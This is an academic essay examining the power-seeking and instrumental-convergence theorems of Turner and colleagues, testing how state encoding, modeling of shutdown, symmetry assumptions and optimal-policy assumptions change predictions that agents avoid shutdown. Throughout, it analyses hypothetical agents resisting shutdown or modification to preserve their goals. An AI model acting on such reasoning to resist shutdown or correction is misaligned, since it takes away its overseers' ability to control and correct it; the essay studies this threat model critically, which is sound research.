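A commenter on Gallow's draft took the stronger view that talk of "most goals" is arbitrary, and that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often the training procedures people actually use produce them. Gallow reasonably asked another critic what distribution to use instead. The frequencies that training produces are the best answer, but nobody can measure them for a superintelligent system before someone builds one. Until then, we would have to estimate them from weaker systems and judge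 whether the stronger system's goals are likely to arise in the same way.

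## How the choice of states changes the result

We need a list of the states that can receive rewards before we can count goals or measure how often training produces them. Two people can describe the same world with different lists, apply the theorems correctly, and reach opposite conclusions.

### Three flavors of candy

In the waiting game, an agent that cares only about where it ends up has a 2/3 chance of waiting if its rewards are independent and identically distributed. Suppose the candy comes in strawberry, lemon and mint. The agent could always choose the flavor, but the modeler didn't think that choice was worth recording. A second modeler gives each flavor its own state. There are now five end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, and only two of them require waiting, so the probability that waiting is optimal falls to 2/5.

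Theorem 6.13 applies to both lists. On the first, it favors waiting, as before. On the second, the three candy outcomes contain a copy of the two outcomes after waiting, so the theorem favors candy. With k flavors, the probability of waiting is 2/(k + 2), which we can make as small as we like by distinguishing more flavors.

This works only because the agent controls the flavor. Suppose it gets a random flavor instead, and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the candy is then worth the average of three rewards, and it beats both chocolate and the hug only 5/18 of the time, so waiting is optimal about 72% of the time, slightly more often than in the version without flavors.

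The second modeler added detail but also changed the assumptions about what the agent might want. Every reward function on the first list corresponds to one on the second list that gives all three flavors the same reward. If the second modeler had used only those reward functions, with the same odds as before, waiting would still have been optimal with probability 2/3. Instead, the second modeler drew a separate reward for each flavor, which allows for an agent that loves mint and hates lemon. Both modelers assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed, but this assumption implies different beliefs about the agent depending on the list, much as "all sizes are equally likely" did for the factory's cubes.

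### A log of every action

Now consider a robot that first chooses off or on and then makes two more choices, each between 0 and 1. If it is on, those choices take it to one of four end states. If it is off, it stays off whatever it chooses. There are five end states, so off is optimal with probability 1/5.

Suppose the state also includes a log of all three actions, which affects nothing else. Choosing off, 0, 0 now leads to a different end state from choosing off, 0, 1, although the only difference is in the log. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discount rate near 1, the results are:

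| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| End states after on | 4 | 4 |
| End states after off | 1 | 4 |
| Probability that off is optimal | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| POWER after choosing on | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| POWER after choosing off | 1/2 | 4/5 |

With the log, the two halves of the diagram are mirror images, so off and on are equally likely to be optimal at every discount rate.

The log has this effect only if it keeps running after the robot is off. If the robot writes the log itself, the entries stop at shutdown, and being off is still one end state. A log like that can even make shutdown less likely to be optimal. Suppose the robot can end up in only two places while it is on, each by two routes. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 1/3. If the robot logs its route, the two places become four end states, and the probability falls to 1/5.

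### The unread blog

Ofer Givoli, a commenter on Turner's posts, gave the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, the diagram becomes a tree in which every choice leads to equally many later choices, and all the states have the same POWER. Givoli concluded that we need a well-chosen distribution of rewards, because otherwise POWER depends on arbitrary decisions about the diagram.

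Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He wrote that he used to think the results needed subjective modeling decisions but had changed his mind. Engineers decide what input an agent receives and what actions it can output. These choices, together with how the world responds, determine the MDP, as long as the agent's next input depends only on its current input and action.

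Turner gave the example of someone claiming that getting caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex different end states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He agreed that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. But the claim is about how the engineers encoded the game, and anyone can check the encoding and see that it is false. The same post appears on Turner's website under the blunter title *MDPs are not subjective*.

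The Pac-Man example also depends on what the "game over" screen shows. In Turner's version, it shows the final configuration of the game, so deaths in different configurations are different end states. A player who escapes the ghost now could still die later in many other configurations, so some of the outcomes that count in favor of escaping are later deaths. If every death led to the same blank screen, these later deaths would add nothing to the count.

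Another commenter objected that choosing the encoding is the subjective step. An engineer could give Pac-Man only three states: the start, the red ghost and living happily ever after. Survival and death would then have one end state each, so neither would be optimal for most reward functions. The commenter thought engineers would reject this encoding because the agent couldn't play well with it, and would reject Givoli's blog because it needlessly complicates the model.

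Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there was one correct encoding. To predict what will happen, he would consider the environment and which encodings engineers might use, decide which reward functions to expect for each encoding, and then apply the theorems. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but he wasn't yet claiming this.

Turner is right that the encoding of an existing machine is a fact about the machine, so theorists can't draw whatever diagram they like. But the result can still change if engineers choose a different encoding, as the candy example shows.

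### When the world keeps the log

Givoli accepted that his argument doesn't apply if the agent can lose its ability to influence the world, as it would with an ordinary off switch. He was thinking of worlds in which every action leaves a trace. Suppose a state lists the position of every atom, and the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, so that different pasts never lead to the same present. Unless two actions have exactly the same effect, we could then work out everything the agent has done from the present state, even if the modeler hasn't added a log of its actions.

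Turner agreed that in such a world most reward functions wouldn't favor any particular kind of action, but he thought this result was about strange goals. If we carry the original reward functions over to the world with a log, they don't depend on the log and still favor avoiding shutdown. The tendency disappears only if we draw new rewards for all the more detailed states. Turner argued that the goals people might give an agent "are generally very structured" and aren't random preferences about its past actions, so we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

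Givoli asked why the log should get special treatment. If a robot works in a room with a security camera, the recording is part of the state too. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect what the camera records, but the imaginary log would keep recording its choices. Givoli suggested imagining the robot shut in a small box instead. It can still leave traces by rearranging whatever is inside, but it is almost as powerless as if it were destroyed.

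The box is a better example than the log because it doesn't need anything supernatural. If there are as many possible arrangements inside the box as outside, and each has an independent reward, the robot has no general reason to stay out. We expect it to stay out because we assume its goals mostly concern the world outside.

Givoli tried to support this assumption with a simplicity prior, which gives a goal more probability if it has a shorter description. He thought simplicity should be part of weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them. Few of the reward functions that depend on the log are simple. There are 2ⁿ possible histories of n yes-or-no actions, so an arbitrary list that assigns each history a reward of 0 or 1 takes 2ⁿ bits, which is more than a million bits for 20 actions. Givoli concluded that adding a log, which is a tiny part of the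 world, shouldn't change what most objectives favor.

Turner pointed out that some goals about the log are very simple. Rewarding the agent if the log begins with a particular sequence takes about one bit per action to specify, and this kind of reward can make any sequence of actions optimal. Givoli answered that we can easily write a goal without instrumental convergence in any world, for example by giving every state the same reward. Turner replied that there are fewer ways to do this when rewards can't depend on a log. He challenged Givoli to write a reward function for ordinary Pac-Man that makes it optimal to start by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but they seem much harder to specify. Givoli accepted that a log makes it easier to reward a particular sequence of actions, but he didn't see why this would change what is optimal for most objectives.

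They didn't resolve the dispute, but both rejected forecasts that treat all the detailed states equally. Turner was also willing to use a simplicity prior, since POWER can be calculated for any distribution with bounded rewards. They needed an estimate of how often goals depend on the log. Suppose a goal ignores the log with probability q and otherwise gives every logged end state an independent reward. Off is then optimal with probability q/5 + (1 − q)/2, which is 0.23 if q is 0.9 and 0.47 if q is 0.1.

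A simplicity prior can supply a value for q, but the value depends on the language we use to describe goals. In a language whose basic terms are motor commands, "choose 0 first" is short and "keep the study clean" is very long. Givoli's intuition that the log hardly matters is reasonable for goals written in ordinary human terms. For a goal a machine acquires in training, we would have to find out which terms are simple for that machine.

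### Goals about whole histories

The log is one example of a wider problem that Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the theorems, had described in an essay on rational agents. If a utility function can depend on the entire history of actions and observations, any behavior maximizes some utility function. That function can assign 1 to whatever the agent would do after each possible history and 0 to everything else. An agent that always chooses the action whose name comes first alphabetically would then be perfectly rational.

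The research group AI Impacts also argues, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that any history of behavior is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Its reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground and notes that others had made this observation before Shah.

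Shah's argument shows that some goal fits any behavior, while the theorems count how many goals favor each option. The count also changes when utility can depend on histories. Suppose that our robot, if it chooses on, spends each of the next two steps in either the kitchen or the study. If it chooses off, it observes nothing but being off, whatever else it chooses. We can compare three kinds of goal, again treating all the outcomes alike:

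| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after on | Outcomes after off | Probability that off is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| All observations | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Only the last observation | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

Turner found that this pattern holds in general. Instrumental convergence doesn't exist for utility over actions and observations, is strong for utility over observations alone, and is moderate for rewards based on states. The gap grows with time. If the robot chooses a room ten times instead of twice, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/1,025 and 1/3, respectively.

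Making a goal depend on more detail can strengthen the result or destroy it, depending on which outcomes the detail divides. If the goal also depends on earlier observations, there are more distinct outcomes in which the robot stays on, but no more in which it is off. If the goal also depends on actions, there are many outcomes in which the robot is off, because an inactive robot can still choose different actions while observing the same thing.

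Turner and colleagues define rewards over states, which is the usual convention for MDPs. It is convenient and isn't based on an analogy to people. But it rules out many goals that would cancel the result, so anyone applying the theorems needs a reason to think real goals have this form.

### Rewards built from features

Designers usually base rewards on a few features, meaning properties they can measure, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, a football-playing AI for scoring touchdowns, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Most rearrangements of such a reward across states would follow no simple rule, and Turner came to think it unrealistic to assume that people might specify any of them. In later work, he rearranged the weights on the features instead.

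He illustrated this with a small grid. The agent can end up on one of two squares on the left or one of three on the right. One left-hand square has a triangle, one right-hand square has a circle, another right-hand square has a star, and the other squares are blank. If each square can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee that going right is optimal for at least half of every orbit. If the reward depends only on the shape, going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the rearranged weights, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

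Using features can also weaken the result. Suppose an environment has 1,000 ways to survive and one way to die, but the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. The 1,000 ways to survive then count as one, and rearranging the two weights favors survival and death equally often.

Sometimes no suitable rearrangement exists. In another of Turner's grids, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. Going left takes the agent to (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 1). If both weights are negative, going left is better, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. Turning a preference for left into one for right requires changing the signs of the weights, which no rearrangement does, even though the grid looks symmetric.

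Turner stated a more general condition. For every plausible goal that favors the smaller set of outcomes, the swap that would make it favor the larger set must produce another plausible goal. For features, it is enough that swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those.

The condition replaces the assumption that any state can receive any reward with one that designers can check. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, they might reward an agent for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. Turner argued that if any resource has a positive weight, the agent will learn to gather it and won't tend to simply die. If all the weights are negative, it will learn to throw its resources away, and after that it won't matter whether it loses. A designer who wants the agent to play well has a reason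 to choose at least one positive weight, so we can predict that the agent will gather resources and tend to stay alive, without counting every possible goal equally.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows formally that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents that maximize rewards built from features tend to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli generalize the approach in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by counting settings of whatever parameters determine a system's decisions, which need not be rewards on states.

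### What state abstraction can settle

Computer scientists have precise methods for deciding whether a distinction between states matters. State abstraction means merging states, usually to make a problem small enough to solve. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) begins with the most general learning problem, where the environment has no known structure. Every history is unique, so at first each one has to count as a separate state. On this view, Givoli's log is the starting point, and a list such as hallway, kitchen, study and off is a simplification that someone has to justify.

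Bisimulation is one standard justification for merging states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same reward and if every action leads from both of them to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. We can merge bisimilar states without changing how much reward an optimal agent can collect. If we know that the robot's reward ignores the log, the off states that differ only in their logs are bisimilar, and merging them restores the original diagram.

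Other abstraction methods merge different sets of states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares bisimulation with model irrelevance, a stricter criterion, and finds that bisimulation can merge more states. It also bounds how much reward an agent can lose if the merged states are only approximately bisimilar.

These methods work well for a known reward function, but the theorems are about all reward functions at once. If we merged only states that are bisimilar under every reward function, we would never merge any, because for any two states some reward function gives them different rewards. If we ignored rewards and compared only transitions, we could put all the states in a single group, since every action leads from that group back to itself. Candy, chocolate and the hug would then become the same state, and the agent would have nothing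 to choose between.

A useful answer lies between these extremes, and finding it requires deciding what rewards can depend on. If they can depend on the kind of treat but not the flavor, bisimulation merges the three candies, and the probability of waiting is 2/3. If they can depend on the flavor, the candies stay separate, and the probability is 2/5. We can calculate the probability once we have decided what rewards can depend on, but we can't make that decision by mathematics alone.

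### The machine's distinctions and ours

Turner's proposal to take the states from the agent's architecture has a clear advantage. A robot's inputs are an engineering fact that anyone can inspect and describe without comparing the robot to a person, so a list of states based on them contains no hidden analogy.

But a machine's inputs determine which differences it can detect, not which ones affect its goals. A camera can produce an enormous number of images, and most differences between them are irrelevant to a cleaning robot's purpose. In another discussion, Turner guessed that a warehouse-cleaning agent rewarded only for its raw observations would probably get stuck looking at a wall that happened to score well. His own procedure therefore includes a separate step for deciding which reward functions to expect.

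*General agents need world models* proves that if an agent is good enough at a large set of simple tasks, we can recover an approximate model of its environment from its policy alone. But the proof assumes that the agent fully observes the state of a Markov process, so the states must be specified before the method can be applied. The method recovers how those states are connected, but not which of them the agent treats as equally good.

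Human interests can help fill this gap, and using them doesn't always introduce an analogy. People who design a cleaning robot want clean floors and don't care about its log, so they write a reward that ignores the log. Their interests therefore help determine the robot's goal, and a modeler who merges states that differ only in the log is describing the robot correctly.

Another modeler might draw the same diagram because one way of being dead seems to a human much like another. That would be a hidden analogy if the modeler had no other reason to think the machine's goal ranked all the off states equally. A machine that learned to value particular contents in a computer's memory could value some off states much more than others, depending on what the memory held at shutdown.

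Researchers can test an existing system by giving it pairs of choices that differ only in some detail, such as a log entry, and checking whether the detail changes what it chooses. If it never does, they have a reason to merge states that differ only in that detail, and the reason doesn't depend on human categories. For a system that nobody has built, they can only repeat the calculation with several plausible encodings and sets of features, and trust the prediction less the more it changes.

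## Shutdown as a dead end, and the symmetries the theorems need

After choosing a list of states, a modeler has to decide which states lead to which. The claim about shutdown requires a state that leads to no other state. The theorems in general also require one part of the resulting diagram to match another exactly.

### One square in eleven

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that introduced the waiting game, Turner adapts an example from a standard AI textbook. A robot moves around a grid of eleven squares and can stay on any of them, but one square is a trap it can never leave. In the textbook, the robot earns a reward for reaching a different square, so it avoids the trap. A skeptic could point out that someone else might reward the trap instead.

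Turner's answer is that if rewards are independent and identically distributed and the robot cares enough about the future, it enters the trap only if the trap has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/11. With more squares, the probability would be smaller. Turner then takes the trap to represent shutdown, and concludes that most goals favor avoiding shutdown in every MDP that models a real task and includes a shutdown state. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues claim this only for "many such situations".

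The probability is low because there is only one trap, and every robot whose favorite square is elsewhere has to keep out of it. With ten traps and ten ordinary squares, the probability would be 1/2.

The figure also depends on what the robot receives after shutdown. Turner gives the trap a random reward like any other square, but many training programs simply stop counting, which amounts to a reward of 0 from then on. For a robot that maximizes its average reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal then depends on the rewards of the other ten squares:

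| Range of the other ten rewards | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/1,024 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 |

The last row is realistic. Designers often give a robot a small penalty for each time step to make it finish sooner. If the robot had no way to finish its task and stop the penalties, it would do best to shut down immediately.

### From a screen to a switch

In Pac-Man, the dead end is the "game over" screen, which anyone can check in the program's code. Turner and colleagues generalize by observing that an agent's task "often represents agent shutdown with terminal states", which is a claim about how people write tasks. In their discussion, they consider an intelligent machine in the real world, whose designers hope to deactivate it if it misbehaves, and warn that this might not work. Nobody has programmed the world to stop when a machine is turned off,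 so modeling shutdown as a terminal state here requires evidence about what actually happens to such machines.

The programming convention is useful bookkeeping and doesn't come from a comparison with death, but it gives us no reason to think that shutdown is permanent for a deployed machine. Programmers usually divide training into episodes, and a terminal state marks the end of one. The program then resets the game and the same agent starts again, so a Pac-Man agent may die thousands of times in training. But in the theorems, the agent stays on the "game over" screen forever.

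### After the machine is off

A machine that is off can't choose between outcomes. This is a fact about hardware, and we can accept it without thinking about death. But modeling shutdown as a terminal state also implies that the machine never runs again and that nothing else in the model ever changes.

Suppose a technician restarts the robot with probability q at each time step, without changing its goal. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, being off costs it nothing, even if q is one in a million. It will eventually be running again with all its options. If it discounts later rewards, whatever it could have earned from the present onward now counts for only a fraction of its former value:

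qγ / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

At a discount rate of 0.99, the fraction is about 91% if q is 0.1 and about 50% if q is 0.01. So a more patient robot has more reason to avoid permanent shutdown but less reason to avoid a temporary one.

People often switch a machine off to change it. If they restart the robot with a different goal, it will no longer work toward the original one. This is a better reason to expect the robot to resist shutdown than the idea that shutdown is a dead end, and it applies even if shutdown lasts only a minute. But it is closer to Gallow's point about agents that preserve their own desires, and it depends on what the operators plan to do.

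If a program runs on only one computer, it can do little for its goal once someone unplugs that computer, but a program with a thousand copies may lose almost nothing. Turner's post illustrates the general point with travel. If you have to reach a random place on Earth as quickly as possible, driving to the nearest airport is probably the best first step. If you have a private jet that can fly anywhere, though, going to the airport doesn't help with most destinations. Similarly, guarding a particular machine is useful for most goals only if the agent has no easier way to carry on.

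Finally, the world keeps changing while the machine is off. Suppose a robot that stays on can keep a house in either of two conditions. If it shuts down, the house drifts at random among three other conditions and spends a third of its time in each. If the rewards for the five conditions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the calculation is the same as for the candy with a random flavor, so shutdown is optimal with probability 5/18, or about 28%.

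A goal that rewards only one of the five conditions can be rearranged to reward any of the others instead. Shutting down is better for the three versions that reward a drifting condition, and staying on is better for the other two. The corollary about shutdown doesn't cover this case, because the house never settles into a single state.

If the only reason to model shutdown as permanent is that death is permanent for animals, the model contains a hidden analogy. For a particular machine, however, the modeler could ask the operators whether they keep backups, how often they restart it, and whether they modify it before restarting it. If a company wipes and scraps its old robots, the modeler has a good reason to treat shutdown as a dead end.

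### Dreamland

Thorstad asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with something larger. In his example, an agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. Dreamland is a network of states in which every state is one step from every other, and each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Engineers would have to build Dreamland, unlike the candy flavors, which redescribed an unchanged world.

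If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorems, entering it tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Suppose Dreamland has a hundred states and the agent has ten other lasting options. With independent and identically distributed rewards, entering Dreamland is optimal in the long run with probability 100/110, or 10/11. Entering would also count as seeking POWER, because if those rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, long-run POWER is 100/101 in Dreamland and 10/11 in a place that offers only the other ten options.

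Thorstad uses the example to argue that the threat isn't durable, meaning that people could easily fix it. He thinks defenders of the theorems have two answers. They can accept that most agents would go and count sheep, but then we could avoid the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but he argues that it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

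The second answer is better. The designers of a cleaning robot don't care which sheep it counts, so their reward function would treat all hundred dream states alike. Teaching the robot about Dreamland wouldn't make it go there, and a forecast of 10/11 would be badly wrong. If we count Dreamland as one option, the probability of entering it falls to 1/11, the same as for an ordinary shutdown state.

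But that figure still counts the other ten options separately. Suppose they are ten places where the robot could stand in a clean house. A goal that concerns only cleanliness gives all ten the same value, so if we merge them as we merged the dream states, two options remain and the probability is 1/2. If the house would stay clean without the robot, such a goal gives being off that same value too.

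To get back to 1/11, defenders need to argue that typical goals distinguish the ten outcomes outside Dreamland but not the hundred inside. This is plausible for machines that people build to change things in the outside world, but it is an assumption about the machines' goals, and the count was supposed to work whatever those goals were. Thorstad's example therefore shows that a dead end in the diagram isn't enough to make shutdown avoidance likely. It doesn't show that shutdown avoidance is unlikely or easy to prevent.

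### Rooms, vases and one-way streets

Turner and colleagues expect matching parts to be common in the structured environments that researchers use to train agents, because they are often spatially regular. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, we can describe its position by a room number and a place within that room. Changing the room number then turns the long-run outcomes in one room into those in another. The robot must be able to move around each room in the same way, but the rooms can look different. A real building could fail this requirement if a single door locks behind the robot.

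Irreversible actions also help because they can create forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues write that such forks "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions", which is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

Their example of a robot in a room with a vase shows how modest the conclusion can be. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking the vase, since a robot with an intact vase can still break it later. But suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes twenty lasting situations. If all twenty are equally likely to be best, the robot eventually breaks the vase half the time, so it doesn't tend to protect the vase even though it tends to keep open the option of breaking it.

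Ofer Givoli, the commenter who came up with the unread blog example, proposed a case without a fork. A car on a one-way street can stop at any of five places, the last of which is like shutdown. If each place is equally likely to be the driver's favorite, a patient driver moves on from the first with probability 4/5. At the second and third places, a driver choosing between the current place and those ahead moves on with probability 3/4 and 2/3. Each move reduces the car's POWER, but the first three moves are still optimal for most goals.

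Turner replied that the two actions don't lead to separate sets of outcomes, since a driver who waits can still reach everything further along the street. He added that most drivers still end up somewhere other than the last place, and four in five do. He also agreed that the paper needed to explain the requirement better, and the final version describes the fork.

### Checking Givoli's list

Givoli later listed four limitations that he thought the paper and the accompanying posts hadn't reasonably explained. He also complained that readers had to understand about twenty formal definitions to tell what the theorems proved.

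He wrote that the theorems generally don't apply to environments with chance events. The final paper does allow chance events, but a copy has to match every relevant probability. In Givoli's version of Pac-Man, a ghost moves at random. The "game over" screen shows where the ghosts are, so a player who dies now is certain to reach a particular screen, while a player who survives for now can't be certain of reaching any particular one. No outcome of surviving therefore matches the outcome of dying, and the paper's Pac-Man result doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the match hard to achieve, and leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

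Some randomness is harmless. If one door in a hallway sticks one time in ten and another sticks one time in five, the routes through them don't match at ordinary discount rates. But the robot eventually gets through either door, so the difference disappears in the long run.

Randomness in the final outcome matters more. Suppose that in the waiting game, an agent that chooses chocolate gets the hug 1% of the time, and an agent that chooses the hug gets chocolate 1% of the time. With evenly spread rewards and a patient agent, the probability that waiting is optimal falls only from 66.7% to 66.3%. This supports Turner's reply to Givoli that the theorems should almost hold in environments that have almost the right symmetries.

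The guarantee for every orbit is more fragile. Suppose four of the five states have a reward of 1 and the other has 0. Without the slips, waiting is strictly better if the 0 is on candy, and the two actions tie in the other four arrangements. With the slips, waiting risks ending in the state with reward 0 if that state is chocolate or the hug, so taking the candy is strictly better in both cases. Taking the candy is now strictly better in two arrangements and waiting in only one, so the guarantee fails for this orbit.

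Givoli also wrote that the theorems may not apply if the agent can go around in loops. That caution is fair, but loops don't rule the theorems out. The main example in the final paper contains loops, and the long-run results allow an agent to divide its time among several states.

His third limit was that the theorems don't apply where the agent can take a reversible action. This is right when comparing two reversible moves. A robot that can return from both the kitchen and the study loses no long-run options by visiting either. But the limit is too strong when the alternative is permanent shutdown. Suppose a robot in a hallway must either shut down or go to the kitchen, where it can stay or come back. Proposition 6.9 applies because staying in the kitchen is a copy of staying off. With evenly spread rewards and a patient robot, going to the kitchen is optimal with probability 7/12.

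In the last item, an action leads to less POWER but is the only way to reach a loop of a certain length. Suppose a robot can go left into a loop of three rooms, where it can't stop, or right to a choice of a hundred sealed rooms. No sealed room is a copy of the loop, so Givoli is right that the theorems don't apply. Yet with evenly spread rewards, going left is optimal in only about one in 39,000 cases. If doors joined three of the hundred rooms in a ring, the theorems would apply, even though a robot that could stop in its favorite room would gain nothing by going around the ring.

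Givoli's list is therefore a good guide to where the proofs don't apply, though parts of it are too broad for the final paper. The proofs give sufficient conditions, so an environment that doesn't meet those conditions may still favor keeping options open, but someone has to check that separately.

### Hidden states and other people

The theorems also assume that the agent can always see which state it is in. Suppose, in the waiting game, that chocolate and the hug are behind two identical doors and the agent can't tell which is which. Waiting is then worth the average of the two rewards. With evenly spread rewards and a patient agent, the probability that waiting is optimal falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because the agent can't make use of the second option even though it is still there. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to agents that can't see everything.

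Other people are harder to represent. In a review of Turner's post, John Wentworth argued that an ordinary MDP treats the whole world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to describe resources, agents that compete for them, or which parts of the world an agent controls. In his example, players of a strategy game build and destroy many things, but what they can do much later depends mostly on a few resource counts. Agents that want to influence distant events will therefore compete for the same few resources. Turner replied "You're right", but he thought the theorems were still worth having because they show what follows once we know certain facts about the diagram.

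Those facts include how people react when an agent resists being switched off. Suppose operators always restart a robot that accepts shutdown, without changing its goal, and always scrap one that resists. If the restarted robot has ten lasting options and the scrapped one has only the scrapheap, the same theorem that predicts resistance in the original diagram implies that accepting shutdown is optimal in the long run with probability 10/11.

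## From optimal policies to retargetable decision-makers

The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, so that we can calculate what the agent does from the diagram and the rewards alone. This is an odd choice, because no known agent acts optimally in a place as complicated as a city. An analogy to clever people may have suggested the assumption, but it can't justify it, because clever people make mistakes and give up.

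### Ngo's objection and Turner's defense

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed this point in an online exchange with Turner, who had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought it depended on how the agent develops. In his view, a highly intelligent planner without goals would probably acquire instrumental ones if trained on a random reward function, but a neural network that starts with random weights would probably get stuck in some mediocre behavior and never form the concept of a goal. He added that people choose the rewards during training, so an agent could become intelligent and still lack what it needs to be ambitious on a large scale.

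Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo replied that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Taken literally, a human's optimal policy is the best arrangement of neurons for reproducing, and someone who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. That policy doesn't help us predict what people do.

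Turner started with optimal policies because they are easier to study than nearly optimal ones, and because researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. If a safety plan fails at the optimum, its supporters need a good reason to think that training will stop short of it. Ngo answered that the convergence proofs cover algorithms that keep a table with an entry for every state, which nobody uses for hard problems. He added that we can understand imperfect agents without knowing what perfect ones do. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he was sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

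Ngo describes an optimal policy as "a cheat sheet", which is different from skill but looks similar in very simple cases. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a child following a card that listed the right reply to every position would play as well as one who understood the game. No card could hold such a list for chess, so a strong chess player must rely on something else.

In his best reply, also about chess, Turner said he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game but was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, we can rule out policies that even we can see are bad for an agent's goal. Turner admitted that this reasoning has limits. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, nearly every optimal policy would include it, but no real agent would find it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because for most goals it is easy to think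 of something better than being off.

A calculation supports him. Suppose a robot knows how to shut down and how to reach nine of a million other outcomes. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed and the robot picks the best outcome it knows how to reach, it shuts down with probability 1/10. An optimal robot would shut down about once in a million cases, but this robot still avoids shutdown nine times out of ten.

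The calculation assumes that the robot judges outcomes by the reward function, and Ngo doubted this too. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, which may be very different from the reward function. Perhaps neural networks easily learn rules of conduct and rarely learn to plan for outcomes. Turner accepted that this was important but thought it was a separate concern. He remained highly skeptical that his idealized theory would make anyone reason worse. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that the error had made his work much less useful.

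### What reward does in training

In a 2022 essay that helps explain this change of mind, Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. He looked at how the training algorithm changes the network. In the methods he had in mind, it adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. Textbooks often describe such an agent instead as learning to maximize its reward.

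Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, such as a tendency to grab any trash in the middle of the camera image. The robot hasn't been acting to get the button pressed, so training hasn't strengthened that motive. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it.

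Turner thought the word "reward" misled people because it suggests pleasure, so he tried replacing it with "cognition-updater". A neutral label like this helps expose a hidden analogy. We can easily believe that a robot seeks reward if we picture a worker seeking a wage, but it is much harder to believe that the robot seeks updates to its own network.

The convergence proofs don't show that real learners become optimal, because they require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner gave the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the conditions of the proofs would eventually send you there to take it, but people can choose never to try it. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a learner in the waiting game could take the candy at first, find it fairly good and never wait. Raising the reward for chocolate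 to 1,000 would then change the optimal policy but not what the learner does.

One objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet most people mainly want other things. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for an agent that wants red objects.

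Some critics reply that the essay covers only a narrow class of algorithms, and Turner has since given up one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn other values before it had any concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. His central point still holds. The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained agent pursues its reward, so we have to find out whether it does.

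In the note conceding Ngo's point, Turner wrote that the theorems still have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". An ontology here is the set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world. Suppose training has given a cleaning robot a planner that represents possible outcomes, such as a clean study or a flat battery, assigns each a value and carries out the plan with the highest-valued outcome. We can rearrange those values as we rearranged rewards. If most of the outcomes the robot distinguishes require it to stay on, most rearrangements favor staying on.

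On this reading, the theorem no longer includes the reward function that engineers wrote. But we now need the machine's own concepts to list the states, whereas Turner had once proposed taking the list from the machine's inputs. We also need evidence that the machine plans in this way.

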